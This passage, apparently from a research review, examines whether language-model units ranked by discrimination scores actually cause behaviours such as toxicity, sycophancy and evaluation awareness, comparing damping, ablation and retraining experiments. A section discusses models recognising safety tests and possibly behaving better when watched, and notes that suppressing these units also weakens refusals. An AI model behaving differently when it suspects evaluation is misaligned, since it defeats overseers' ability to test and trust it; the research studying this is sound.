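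| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 7% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 2% | 117% |

The last two columns refer to a much larger selection. DPO changed the activations of units throughout the model, mostly by small amounts. In 52% to 58% of the units, the change reduced what the unit wrote in the toxic direction, and in the rest it increased it. Yang and colleagues divided the units that had moved away from toxicity into four groups:

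| Output vector | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls |
| Toxic | Negative | Becomes more negative |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Moves up towards zero or beyond |

Anti-toxic units have output vectors that point away from the toxic direction, so raising their activations makes the text less toxic. Activations can be negative because the non-linear functions in these models allow small negative values. About half of all units in the three larger models have negative activations on average, as do 87% of units in GPT-2 Medium. An anti-toxic unit with a negative activation pushes the output slightly towards toxicity, and moving the activation towards zero reduces that effect. Lee and colleagues had considered only the group in the first row.

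Patching all four groups recovered between 85% and 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This is less impressive because Yang and colleagues chose the units after seeing how DPO had changed them. They copied the changes that reduced toxicity and left out the ones that increased it, so it isn't surprising that patching sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did. Patching a random half of the units would be a useful comparison. They did patch the units that had moved towards toxicity, which made the models more toxic, as expected.

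Their next experiment is stronger evidence because it didn't use the activations after DPO. They changed the activations of about 55% of the units by only 1% each, lowering those of toxic units and raising those of anti-toxic units. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B the score was again 0.241. Other ways of choosing the 55%, such as taking the units with the smallest activations, gave similar reductions. The edited models reproduced Wikipedia text somewhat less accurately, and Yang and colleagues chose the 55% partly because it gave the best compromise between reducing toxicity and preserving accuracy.

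Many tiny changes in the right direction can therefore substantially reduce toxicity, and the exact choice of units matters little, as one would expect if many units each contribute a little to the behaviour.

The 256 units were still unusual. If effects simply added up, each would account for about 13 to 130 times as much of DPO's reduction as the average unit in the four groups. They recovered so little because there were so few of them, much as the strongest genetic variants for height explain only a small part of its variation. But the effects evidently don't just add up, because in Mistral, patching some 70,000 toxic-aligned units with positive activations recovered less than patching the 256 most toxic-aligned ones.

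These results concern how DPO reduces toxicity, not how the original model produces it. DPO normally penalises moving far from the original model, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why its changes are small and spread across many units. A unit could be a major cause of toxicity and still hardly change during DPO. The 3% figure for Llama therefore doesn't mean that the 256 units cause 3% of its toxicity. Similarly, a core gene's small share of heritability doesn't show what would happen without that gene.

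Representing toxicity as a single direction may also be too simple. Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2 Medium, each associated with different kinds of toxic words, and found that many units were toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another.

### Flipping hundreds of dimensions

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) studied individual coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP units. They recorded whether each coordinate was positive or negative for each word in the vocabulary. They then scored how well a coordinate's sign separated the words for a concept, such as animals or colours, from all other words. This is a discrimination score, but for neutral concepts rather than unwanted behaviours.

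To test for a causal effect, they reversed the signs of a concept's high-scoring coordinates near the end of the network and measured how highly the model scored the concept's words as the next token. They did this for five concepts in each of four models. In 18 of the 20 cases, the scores fell by between 5 and 24 points. Reversing the same number of random coordinates lowered the scores by at most 4.3 points.

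Selecting coordinates by a discrimination score worked here, since the selected coordinates clearly had a specific effect as a group. But reversing a few of the best ones did very little, and the effect appeared only when Nalagatla and colleagues reversed about 200 to 500 together, out of the 2,560 to 5,120 in each model. They measured next-token scores and do not claim that the model could still write fluent text with the concept suppressed.

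Changing a concept may require hundreds of coordinates because of the choice of coordinates, even if the concept is a single direction. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a direction will usually have a component along nearly every coordinate. Suppose a concept is one direction spread evenly over 2,560 coordinates. Reversing 200 of them removes 2 × 200 / 2,560, or about 16%, of the signal along that direction, and reversing 500 removes 39%. Judged by its coordinates, the concept would seem to depend on many small contributions, although a researcher who knew the direction could remove it with a single operation.

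However, this example predicts a steady decline rather than an effect that starts only after a few hundred reversals. Such a threshold suggests that later layers can correct small disturbances, or that the unchanged coordinates are enough until too many have been reversed.

### A hundred units for subject–verb agreement

Other behaviours depend on far fewer units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". The behaviour measure M is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. They ranked the MLP units by attribution scores on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 new pairs.

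They ran two tests on the highest-ranked units, which they call a circuit. Let M_all be the average value of M in the intact model and M_none its value when every MLP unit is fixed at its average activation. In the first test, they kept the circuit and fixed all the other units at their averages. The result, M_circuit, gives the circuit's faithfulness:

(M_circuit − M_none) / (M_all − M_none)

If M is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every unit fixed and 3.6 with only the circuit working normally, the faithfulness is 0.9. The second test fixed the circuit and let all the other units work normally. The same formula should then give a value near 0, which would mean the other units cannot produce the behaviour without the circuit. The first test checks whether the circuit is sufficient, and the second checks whether it is necessary.

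About 100 units were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has 458,752 MLP units, so 200 is fewer than one in 2,000. Arora and colleagues count a unit separately at each position in a sentence, so the number of distinct units may be smaller.

A single unit can also have a large effect. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found a unit in layer 23 that responds just before a state capital appears in a text. By changing only this unit's activation, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. Some studies also find that refusal of harmful requests is concentrated in a few units.

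Both tests are limited to sentences from four simple templates. Mean ablation also leaves in place whatever those sentences have in common, including the cue that a verb comes next. The 200 units therefore control the choice between singular and plural, but the model needs many other units to produce a verb at all.

### What makes a behaviour look concentrated or spread out

In the toxicity experiments, 256 MLP units recovered 3% of DPO's effect on toxicity, while in the grammar experiments 200 MLP units accounted for almost all of the choice of verb form. Both sets of experiments included Llama 3.1 8B, so neither the model nor the type of unit can explain the difference.

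The most likely explanation is that toxicity is a much broader behaviour than subject–verb agreement. Agreement is a choice between two forms of one word, while the toxicity score covers 20 tokens of free text after each of 1,199 prompts. Some units may promote obscenities, others threats, and others contempt for a group of people. If so, a narrower measure, such as the preference for one insult over a polite word in a fixed sentence, might depend on a few hundred units even in the same model. Agreement might involve thousands of units if researchers measured it over all the sentences people write.

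A poor ranking method also makes a behaviour look more spread out than it is, because the important units are scattered down the list. When Arora and colleagues switched from integrated gradients, a common attribution method, to a newer one called RelP, they needed fewer units for the same faithfulness. Yang and colleagues ranked units by their alignment with a probe on the final layer, which ignores how later layers transform an early unit's output. The best 256 units for reducing toxicity might therefore recover considerably more of the effect than theirs did. But theirs recovered only 3% in Llama, so recovering most of it would take a very large improvement.

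The choice of components can make a similar difference. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many components when they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's summed output instead of the activations a_j. The non-linear function acts separately on each activation but not on each coordinate of the sum, and acting on activations separately makes training more likely to give individual units distinct roles. This matters particularly for toxicity scores because Suau and colleagues' method includes these output coordinates among its units.

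Finally, the result depends on the intervention. DPO makes small changes in many places, and these will suggest that the behaviour depends on many small contributions, even if silencing a few units would have a large effect. Silencing units and copying the effects of training can therefore give different results for the same model.

### What this means for a ranked list

If a behaviour depends on a few hundred units, a short list can in principle contain nearly all of them, but choosing the right units is difficult. Arora and colleagues used attribution scores to choose their 200 units, so their result doesn't show that ranking units by AUROC would find the same ones.

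If thousands of units contribute, even a perfect ranking has limited use, because damping the top 100 will remove only a small part of the behaviour and the order further down hardly matters. It makes more sense to change many units slightly or to shift the residual stream along a direction, as Yang and colleagues did, although the same units may also serve other behaviours. A name such as "toxicity neuron" is also misleading for a unit that contributes a ten-thousandth of the effect. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* raises the same problem in genetics, where it is a question what it means to call an individual variant causal when its effect is so small.

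An omnigenic behaviour would have a small core of units with strong direct effects and a large periphery of units with weak ones. The core could still be a good target for ablation, even if it accounts for little of the natural variation in the behaviour. But ranking units by discrimination score might not identify the core, because peripheral units could separate toxic from clean text just as well and would far outnumber core units.

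The threshold that Nalagatla and colleagues found creates a different problem, because when a behaviour changes only after hundreds of components have changed together, ablating any one of them has almost no effect. A researcher who relied on single ablations would discard all of these components, although changing them together has a large effect.

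## Does the behaviour change when the top-scoring units are damped or silenced?

The behaviour becomes rarer in most published experiments, and in some it almost disappears. These experiments damped, silenced or retrained components with high scores for toxicity, sycophancy or awareness of being tested. Their results are the best evidence that units with high discrimination scores help cause the behaviour. But each experiment changed a large set of units at once, so the results don't show whether any particular unit in the set contributes.

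### Damping in proportion to the score

Once Suau and colleagues have an AUROC for every unit, they multiply the activation of each unit that scores above 0.5 by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

and leave the other units alone. A unit that scores 0.51 keeps 98% of its activation, while a perfect classifier would be silenced. The strongest units in their models had an α of about 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. The multiplication comes before the non-linear function, so a developer can build it into the model's weights and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

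The formula damps higher-scoring units more, as if the score measured how much a unit contributes. In the invented example above, unit A has an AUROC of 0.92 and would lose 84% of its activation. Unit B has an AUROC of 0.58 and would lose 16%, although its effect on toxicity is 15 times as large as unit A's.

The researchers tested the method on seven models, using 5,000 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Each model continued each opening 25 times, and the toxicity score is the share of openings with at least one continuation that a classifier labelled toxic. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check for general damage to the models. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones.

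They compared this graded damping with setting the top-scoring units to zero. For zeroing, they chose the number of units separately for each model, taking whichever number reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2. The table gives toxicity, with the factor by which it fell, and perplexity:

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, zeroing | Toxicity, graded damping | Perplexity: unedited / zeroing / damping |
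|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 (1.1×) | 0.289 (1.3×) | 29.07 / 28.90 / 28.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.382 | 0.346 (1.1×) | 0.180 (2.1×) | 9.00 / 8.99 / 9.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.395 | 0.389 (1.0×) | 0.243 (1.6×) | 7.39 / 7.38 / 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 (1.1×) | 0.187 (1.8×) | 5.98 / 6.04 / 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 (1.1×) | 0.240 (1.6×) | 5.72 / 5.78 / 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 (2.9×) | 0.218 (1.7×) | 5.98 / 7.92 / 7.96 |
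| Mistral 7B | 0.380 | 0.103 (3.7×) | 0.173 (2.2×) | 6.24 / 6.78 / 6.96 |

Graded damping reduced toxicity in all seven models, usually with a small rise in perplexity. The toxicity score probably understates the reduction, because it is the share of openings that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. For openings that were already toxic, Mistral's score fell from 0.738 to 0.486, a factor of 1.5. If each continuation of these openings had the same chance of being toxic, that chance would have fallen from 5.2% to 2.6%, a factor of 2.

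*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) repeats the test on newer models and reports that graded damping again cut toxicity, by a factor of 2.0 in Gemma 2 2B and 3.1 in Llama 3 8B. A method that shifts activations from their typical values on toxic text towards their typical values on clean text cut it more, by factors of 7.5 and 4.3 respectively.

### Is the effect specific to toxicity?

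The best evidence that the effect is more than general damage comes from a control in MPT-7B. Suau and colleagues halved the activations of five random sets of units, and perplexity rose but toxicity hardly changed. The rise in perplexity shows that halving the random units did impair the model, so general damage of that kind evidently doesn't make MPT-7B less toxic.

They report this control for one model and for uniform halving, not for the graded method, and results from one model may not hold for another. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) chose five matched random interventions in advance for each of several models and compared them with edits meant to stop endless repetition. It selected the units for these edits by attribution scores instead of discrimination scores. In several settings, the selected edit beat all five random ones. But in one model, with step-by-step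 reasoning switched on, one of 48 texts still looped after the selected edit, and four of the five random edits did at least as well.

Human ratings also support a specific effect on toxicity. Suau and colleagues showed annotators pairs of continuations, one from an original model and one from its damped version. The damped version was less toxic in 35% of pairs and more toxic in 14%. It was also less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%, so damping does make the text somewhat worse. But among pairs judged equally coherent, the damped version was still less toxic in 35% and more toxic in only 6%, so incoherence can't explain most of the improvement.

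Damping also made toxic text less probable. In MPT-7B, perplexity on toxic comments doubled from about 197 to 398, while on Wikipedia articles it rose only from 6.0 to 6.3. But comments differ from encyclopaedia articles in much more than toxicity, so civil comments from the same website would be a better comparison. If perplexity doubled on those too, the damped units would be needed for informal writing in general.

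Damping weakened some abilities. Falcon 7B's accuracy on trivia questions fell by 15.5 percentage points, or by about 9 points when longer answers containing the original answer count as correct. In a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions, damping roughly halved toxicity on average when the prompt demanded hostile text, but toxicity fell only from 0.767 to 0.697 when the prompt asked for the words of a "combative, unethical, and foolish" person. Suau and colleagues suggest that the sentences used to score the units didn't cover those concepts.

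### Zeroing too many units

More silencing did not always mean less toxicity. In MPT-7B, zeroing more than about 2,000 units raised both toxicity and perplexity. Suau and colleagues compared several interventions on this model:

| Intervention | Units changed | Fall in toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Best number | 1.1× | 0.06 |
| Zeroing | All above 0.5 | Not reported | To over 1,000 |
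| Same factor for every unit | Best number | 2.3× | 0.92 |
| Same factor for every unit | All above 0.5 | Not reported | To over 1,000 |
| Graded damping | All above 0.5 | 1.8× | 0.34 |

A model with a perplexity above 1,000 can no longer write coherent text. Grading the damping by score avoids this because most units that score above 0.5 are only slightly above it, so they keep nearly all of their activation. The best uniform setting, a factor of 0.5, reduced toxicity more than grading did but also raised perplexity more. Grading therefore makes the method safe to apply without tuning, but there is no sign that it directs the damping towards the units with the largest effects.

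In Llama 2 and Mistral, unlike the other five models, zeroing was clearly more effective than graded damping. It also raised perplexity less than damping did in Mistral, but in Llama 2 it lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.0% to 31.8%, compared with 46.4% after damping. Both models use gated MLP layers, in which each activation a_j is the product of two numbers with separate weights. Suau and colleagues score and damp the two numbers separately, so their "neurons" in these models are not quite units in the sense used here. They suggest that the gated design may explain why these two models differ from the others, but did not test this.

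Damping the top-scoring units in the Falcon models showed that they matter for toxicity, whereas zeroing alone would have suggested that they hardly do. In 2022, some of the same researchers had found that raising the top-scoring units for a concept made a model write about it, but setting those units to zero did not remove the concept. Those units were therefore sufficient to produce the concept but apparently not necessary for it.

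Near-copies of a unit get similar AUROCs, so damping the top-scoring units affects the copies together. These units may therefore be better targets for intervention than the few hallucination neurons that a sparse classifier selects.

### Models that handle images

*SGM* applies graded damping to models that take images as well as text. It calculates each unit's highest activation over the combined sequence of image and text tokens, and damps units only in the layers that process the two together. It scores the units on 2,163 toxic texts about images, each paired with a harmless rewrite, which removes much of the confounding.

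In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5% after the intervention. Three human annotators found a fall from 48% to 5%. Refusals don't explain the change, since the model refused only 0.6% of requests before the intervention and 0.2% afterwards. Its score on a test of general ability with images dropped by about 7%.

This is a large effect, but the paper describes no random control. The test prompts also resembled those used to select the units. *SGM* prompted models to describe pictures in profane or aggressive language, both to produce the toxic examples and to test the damped models, though with different images. Units that help the model follow such instructions would score well, and damping them would lower the harmful rate without necessarily affecting other kinds of toxicity.

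A second experiment in the paper is more informative about selection. The researchers applied damping factors calculated from text alone to the same model. The harmful rate on 313 test examples was 6%, the same as with factors calculated from images and text. But 161 of the answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with three for the factors from images and text, and the model kept only 78.7% of its general ability instead of 92.9%. The harmful rate alone therefore could not have shown which set of factors was better, and the text-only set probably lowered that rate partly by cutting answers short.

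### Retraining for sycophancy

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, retrained selected components instead of damping them. They trained a linear classifier to recognise sycophantic answers from sparse autoencoder features in several layers of Gemma 2. They then mapped the classifier's weights back to the coordinates of each MLP layer's input and kept the coordinates with the largest weights, which were 3.2% of the candidates in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model. Finally, they retrained each model on non-sycophantic answers, changing only the model weights attached to those coordinates. The paper calls the coordinates neurons, but they are positions in an MLP layer's input and output vectors, not its individual activations.

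The researchers used three sets of questions that offer a sycophantic and a neutral answer. The models chose the sycophantic one this often, in per cent:

| Questions | 2B, before | 2B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

Sycophancy fell on two sets and rose on the third, although O'Brien and colleagues describe it as falling on all three. The 2B model's results of 50.0% and 50.2% are what random guessing would give, so the model may have stopped deferring to the user or stopped taking the question into account. On other tests, both models mirrored the user's opinions less but accepted delusional statements slightly more.

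Retraining is weak evidence that the selected components caused the original behaviour, because a component that had nothing to do with sycophancy could be trained to counteract it. O'Brien and colleagues did not run the relevant control, which is to retrain an equally large random selection. They did repeat the procedure with a classifier trained on the raw activations, whose largest weights were very different. The results followed the same pattern, with the 2B model at 50.3%, 54.0% and 86.4% on the three sets, so the exact selection evidently didn't matter much.

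### Awareness of being tested

The most thorough experiment concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Models that reason step by step sometimes write this down, for example by remarking that the user may be checking whether they follow their guidelines. Developers worry that a model that recognises a safety test will behave better in it than in ordinary use.

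Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B and three training stages of OLMo 3. They compared each unit's activations on sentences that voice a suspicion of being evaluated with its activations on the rest of the reasoning in the same transcripts, so both sets of tokens come from the same requests. They ranked all 1,769,472 MLP units by the absolute value of Cohen's d, so the list includes both units that are more active in those sentences and units that are less active.

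The intervention fixed each selected unit at its average activation outside the suspicious sentences while the model processed the prompt and generated its response. This removes the difference in activation that gave the unit its score but keeps the unit's normal contribution. Fixing 5,000 units, about 0.3% of the total, cut the rate of voiced suspicion to at most 1.4% in every combination of model and test, from starting rates of 12.6% to 51.8%. Doing the same to randomly chosen units, with the same number in each layer, had little effect.

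Replacing units selected on one collection of harmful requests also suppressed the behaviour on others. On a test built to provoke suspicion, replacing 1,000 units in QwQ-32B lowered the rate of the behaviour from 18.7% to 2.7%, but there was no random control. Accuracy in science, mathematics and following instructions showed no large decline, even with 30,000 units replaced. Those checks used about 100 questions per subject and two runs, so they could have missed small losses.

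The selection probably worked so well because Feng and colleagues scored units on text that the model itself was writing, whereas Suau and colleagues scored them on comments that the model only read. A unit that promotes the word "test" is active just when the model writes that it suspects a test. Feng and colleagues looked at which tokens the highest-ranked units promote, reversing the sign for units that are less active when the model writes such sentences. Of 20 such units, nine had at least five words related to testing among their top ten tokens.

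The model may have stopped recognising tests, or only stopped mentioning them. To check, Feng and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish testing from real use, and applied it to fixed text with and without the intervention. On passages that express suspicion, replacing 30,000 selected units lowered the probe's score by 4.09, compared with 0.48 for random units. On the prompts alone, before the model had written anything, the drops were 1.98 and 1.07. The selected units therefore seem to affect recognition itself, but replacing random units produced more than half the effect on prompts, and the evidence is still clearest for an effect on what the model writes.

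### Pleiotropy

As a side effect, replacing the units made QwQ-32B less likely to refuse harmful requests. This resembles pleiotropy in genetics, where one gene has several effects. The sickle-cell variant, for example, protects people with one copy against malaria but gives people with two copies a serious blood disease. Someone who measured only one of these effects would badly misjudge the effect of removing the variant.

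Suppressing the units reduced both the model's remarks about being tested and its refusals. Refusals may have fallen because the model was less likely to think it was being tested, or because suppressing the units reduced refusals directly. Feng and colleagues estimated how much each route contributed. The missing remarks about testing accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half came directly from the units' output to the residual stream, part of which points along a direction associated with refusal. When they left that part of the output unchanged, about half of the lost refusals returned and voiced suspicion remained rare. The rest of the fall may come from weaker unspoken awareness of testing or from other internal changes. These shares are rough, since the 95% interval for the direct route runs from 0% to 97% for 5,000 units, though it narrows for larger sets.

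Suppose a developer suppresses a model's awareness of being tested to make a safety test more realistic, and finds that the model refuses less often. The model might behave worse when it believes nobody is checking, or the intervention might have weakened refusal directly. Unless the developer separates these two explanations, they could report a problem that the unedited model doesn't have.

The side effect on refusals may also arise because the set mixes units with different effects, rather than because individual units affect both behaviours. Only 111 of the top 30,000 units had output vectors strongly aligned with refusal, although this is about four times as many as in random sets. One of the highest-ranked units promotes words such as "refuse" and "avoid". Perhaps some of the selected units produce remarks about testing and others produce refusals, and both kinds score well because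 the two behaviours tend to occur together. Geneticists have the same difficulty when a stretch of DNA is associated with two diseases, since one variant may affect both or two correlated neighbours may affect one each. If the set is mixed, a smaller selection should have fewer side effects, as it did in QwQ-32B, where replacing 1,000 units greatly reduced voiced suspicion and left refusals nearly unchanged.

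### From the set to its members

If damping a selected set of units reduces a behaviour and damping random sets does not, the selected set very probably contains some units that cause the behaviour, but this doesn't show that most of them do. Suau and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call the experts they selected in MPT-7B "toxicity-generating neurons".

Suppose that 800 of the 655,360 units scored in MPT-7B promote toxicity, all equally strongly, and that 400 of these are among the 4,000 with the highest scores. A random set of 4,000 would contain about five of the 800. Damping the top-scoring set would then have about 80 times the effect of damping a random set, even though 90% of the units in it do not promote toxicity and half of the units that do are outside it.

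Some of the selected units may suppress the behaviour. If 500 of them promote toxicity, 100 suppress it, and each unit has an equally strong effect, damping all 600 has the same net effect as damping 400 that promote it. The developer would reduce toxicity more by damping only the 500, but an experiment on the whole set cannot reveal the 100 that suppress it.

A group effect also doesn't show that higher-ranked units have larger effects. Suau and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both varied the number of units, but each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so a steady increase in the effect could come from rank or simply from the number of units. Testing separate bands of equal size, such as units ranked 1 to 1,000, 1,001 to 2,000 and 10,001 to 11,000, would distinguish the two. The random controls can't replace this test, because Feng and colleagues drew theirs from outside the top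 50,000 and so never compared the top of the list with the middle.

For the graded method, a researcher could also shuffle the damping factors among the selected units within each layer. Each layer would keep the same set of factors, but a unit's factor would no longer depend on its score. If toxicity fell just as far and perplexity rose no more, the scores would matter only for selecting the units, not for setting how much to damp each one. None of these studies reports this control.

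Low-scoring units may also affect toxicity. If damping a random set of 4,000 units lowered toxicity by 0.2%, the effect would be too small to notice. But MPT-7B has about 164 such sets, and if their effects add up, damping all of them would lower toxicity by about a third. The experiments on preference training showed that tiny changes to about half of a model's units can reduce toxicity substantially. *SGM* also reports that lowering its threshold below 0.5 can increase the harmful rate. At those thresholds, its formula amplifies units that are more active on harmless text, so those units apparently have some influence, unless the amplification just disrupts the model.

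Random units are also an easy comparison because their activations vary little. Feng and colleagues fixed each unit at its average activation. During a suspicious sentence, this changes a selected unit more than a random one, because the selected unit would otherwise have moved far from its average. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) used harder comparisons when it silenced neurons that a probe had selected on mathematics problems. Accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Intervening on four other kinds of component known to be unusual, including those with exceptionally large activations, lowered accuracy by at most 9.4 percentage points.

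For toxicity, a stricter comparison would be to damp units selected in the same way for a different label, such as angry but civil comments against calm ones. These units would be just as active and would separate their two kinds of text equally well. If damping them reduced toxicity as much, the units originally selected for toxicity would be units for anger or informal language, and toxicity would be only one result of these.

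## Do discrimination rankings and causal rankings pick the same units?

The two kinds of ranking agree more often than chance, but their top entries are mostly different. Experiments that damp a whole set of high-scoring units can't show whether a unit's score predicts the size of its effect. Testing this requires ranking the same components twice, once by how well they signal a behaviour and once by how much they affect it. Few studies have done this, and most of them ranked something other than MLP units or studied a harmless behaviour.

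### Selective units in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked the question about image classifiers. They gave each unit a selectivity index. Let μ_max be the unit's average activation on the class of images that activates it most, and μ_rest its average on all the other classes. The index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

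which is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In their larger networks, a "unit" is a whole feature map, the activations that one filter produces across an image.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In a larger one that sorts photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. One possible reason is that the index, like AUROC, ignores the size of the activations. A unit with average activations of 0.01 and 0 scores 1, the same as a unit with averages of 10 and 0.

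Another reason is that the loss is measured over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 points on youth hostels. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. Selectivity was a poor predictor of the fall in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a good predictor of the largest fall in any one class.

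Taking each unit's largest accuracy drop across 365 classes can overstate its effect, because each class had only 200 test images. If removing a unit changed 5% of the results at random, the largest drop would be about 5 points, but for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, the observed drop exceeded 10 points. Studies of language models should measure the unwanted behaviour itself, because removing a unit that matters for insults may have no visible effect on perplexity.

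Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add that the class that suffers most is not always the one the unit responds to. In their own experiment, they penalised selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss function. One network became over 2% more accurate. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% drop in accuracy. Networks can therefore learn to classify images with hardly any selective units, but this doesn't show that the selective units in an ordinary network do nothing. A language model could perhaps learn to insult people without any unit that responds specifically to insults, but a developer has to deal with the units the model actually has.

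### Removing the lowest-ranked units first

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested three ways of ranking neurons for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, where they defined a neuron as one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a word at a given layer. Two rankings came from trained classifiers. The third used the difference between a neuron's average activations on, for example, past-tense and present-tense words.

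That difference is Cohen's d multiplied by the standard deviation, d × σ_j. It therefore includes every factor in the attribution formula given earlier except the output weight.

Zeroing neurons revealed little. In most settings, 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons could be zeroed without changing the output, and zeroing more mainly made the model produce common words or stray punctuation. In some settings, zeroing from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing from the top. On this evidence alone, the rankings would seem useless.

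Antverg and Belinkov then tried shifting the selected neurons' values. To change a verb from present to past, for example, they moved the neurons from their present-tense averages towards their past-tense averages, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. They counted a success only if the model kept the word and changed the property, as in "makes" becoming "made". With this intervention, the top-ranked neurons did better than random ones in every setting, and the bottom-ranked ones had no effect. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons succeeded for 37% of words, while zeroing 50 neurons chosen by the same ranking never succeeded.

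The ranking by difference in averages gave the best intervention results in most cases, even though classifiers that used its top neurons were usually less accurate than those that used the other rankings. But this ranking had an advantage, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and so moves the top-ranked neurons furthest. A fairer test would move each selected set by the same total distance.

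### The top neuron for copying an address

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared a ranking by signal with a ranking by ablation in five language models. They gave each model a record with a website's domain name and IP address (its numerical address on the internet) and asked for one of the two, so the model only had to copy the answer from the prompt.

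Kadir and colleagues first looked for attention heads that mattered for this task. Heads are parts of an attention layer that work in parallel, each moving its own information between tokens. In each model, between one and nine heads passed a series of causal and other checks. The researchers then ranked the neurons in those heads, using "neuron" to mean a single dimension of a head's output.

The causal ranking scored each neuron by how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token fell when that neuron alone was set to zero. The discrimination ranking used information gain. Each neuron's activations were sorted into eight bins, and the gain was how much knowing the bin reduced uncertainty about the type of prompt. With equal numbers of two types, the uncertainty starts at one bit. If 90% of the prompts in every bin were of one type or the other, 0.47 bits would remain and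 the gain would be 0.53 bits.

| Model | Heads searched | Top neurons in the two rankings | AUROC of the causal top neuron | Its AUROC on new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5 | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
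| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |

The discrimination and causal rankings picked the same neuron in one of the five models. Agreement on the attention head is weak evidence that the rankings pick the same units in Qwen3-8B, where only one head was left to search, and in Gemma 4 E2B, where there were two.

Matching the top neuron exactly is a demanding test, however. Information gain can't exceed one bit, so neurons that separate the prompts perfectly all tie, and their order is arbitrary. In four models the neuron with the largest causal effect was also an excellent signal, which suggests that such ties or near-ties were common. The prompts also differed in more than the task, because one type asked for an address from a record and the other asked an arithmetic question with no record. A neuron that merely responds to the presence of a record would score well. Kadir and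 colleagues ran each model once, and checking whether the two top neurons match doesn't show how much smaller the effect of the one with the highest information gain was.

The two rankings disagree more clearly in Qwen3-8B. The neuron with the largest effect had an AUROC of 0.665, below the average of 0.728 for randomly chosen neurons, so an AUROC ranking would not have selected it.

The last column of the table uses records that another institution collected, with trivia questions as the negative examples. In three of the models, the causally chosen neuron fell below chance as a signal on these records, whereas detectors that used whole heads kept an AUROC of at least 0.971. A neuron that has a large effect on a task is evidently not always a reliable signal of that task on new data.

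### A truth probe's features

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, instead of neurons. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively, with "True" or "False". Their first ranking was by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the direction read by a probe that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Their second was by the average size of the gradient, with respect to each feature's activation, of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

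The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give about 0.02, 0.6 and 2.4. The overlap is small, at about 12%, but far larger than chance.

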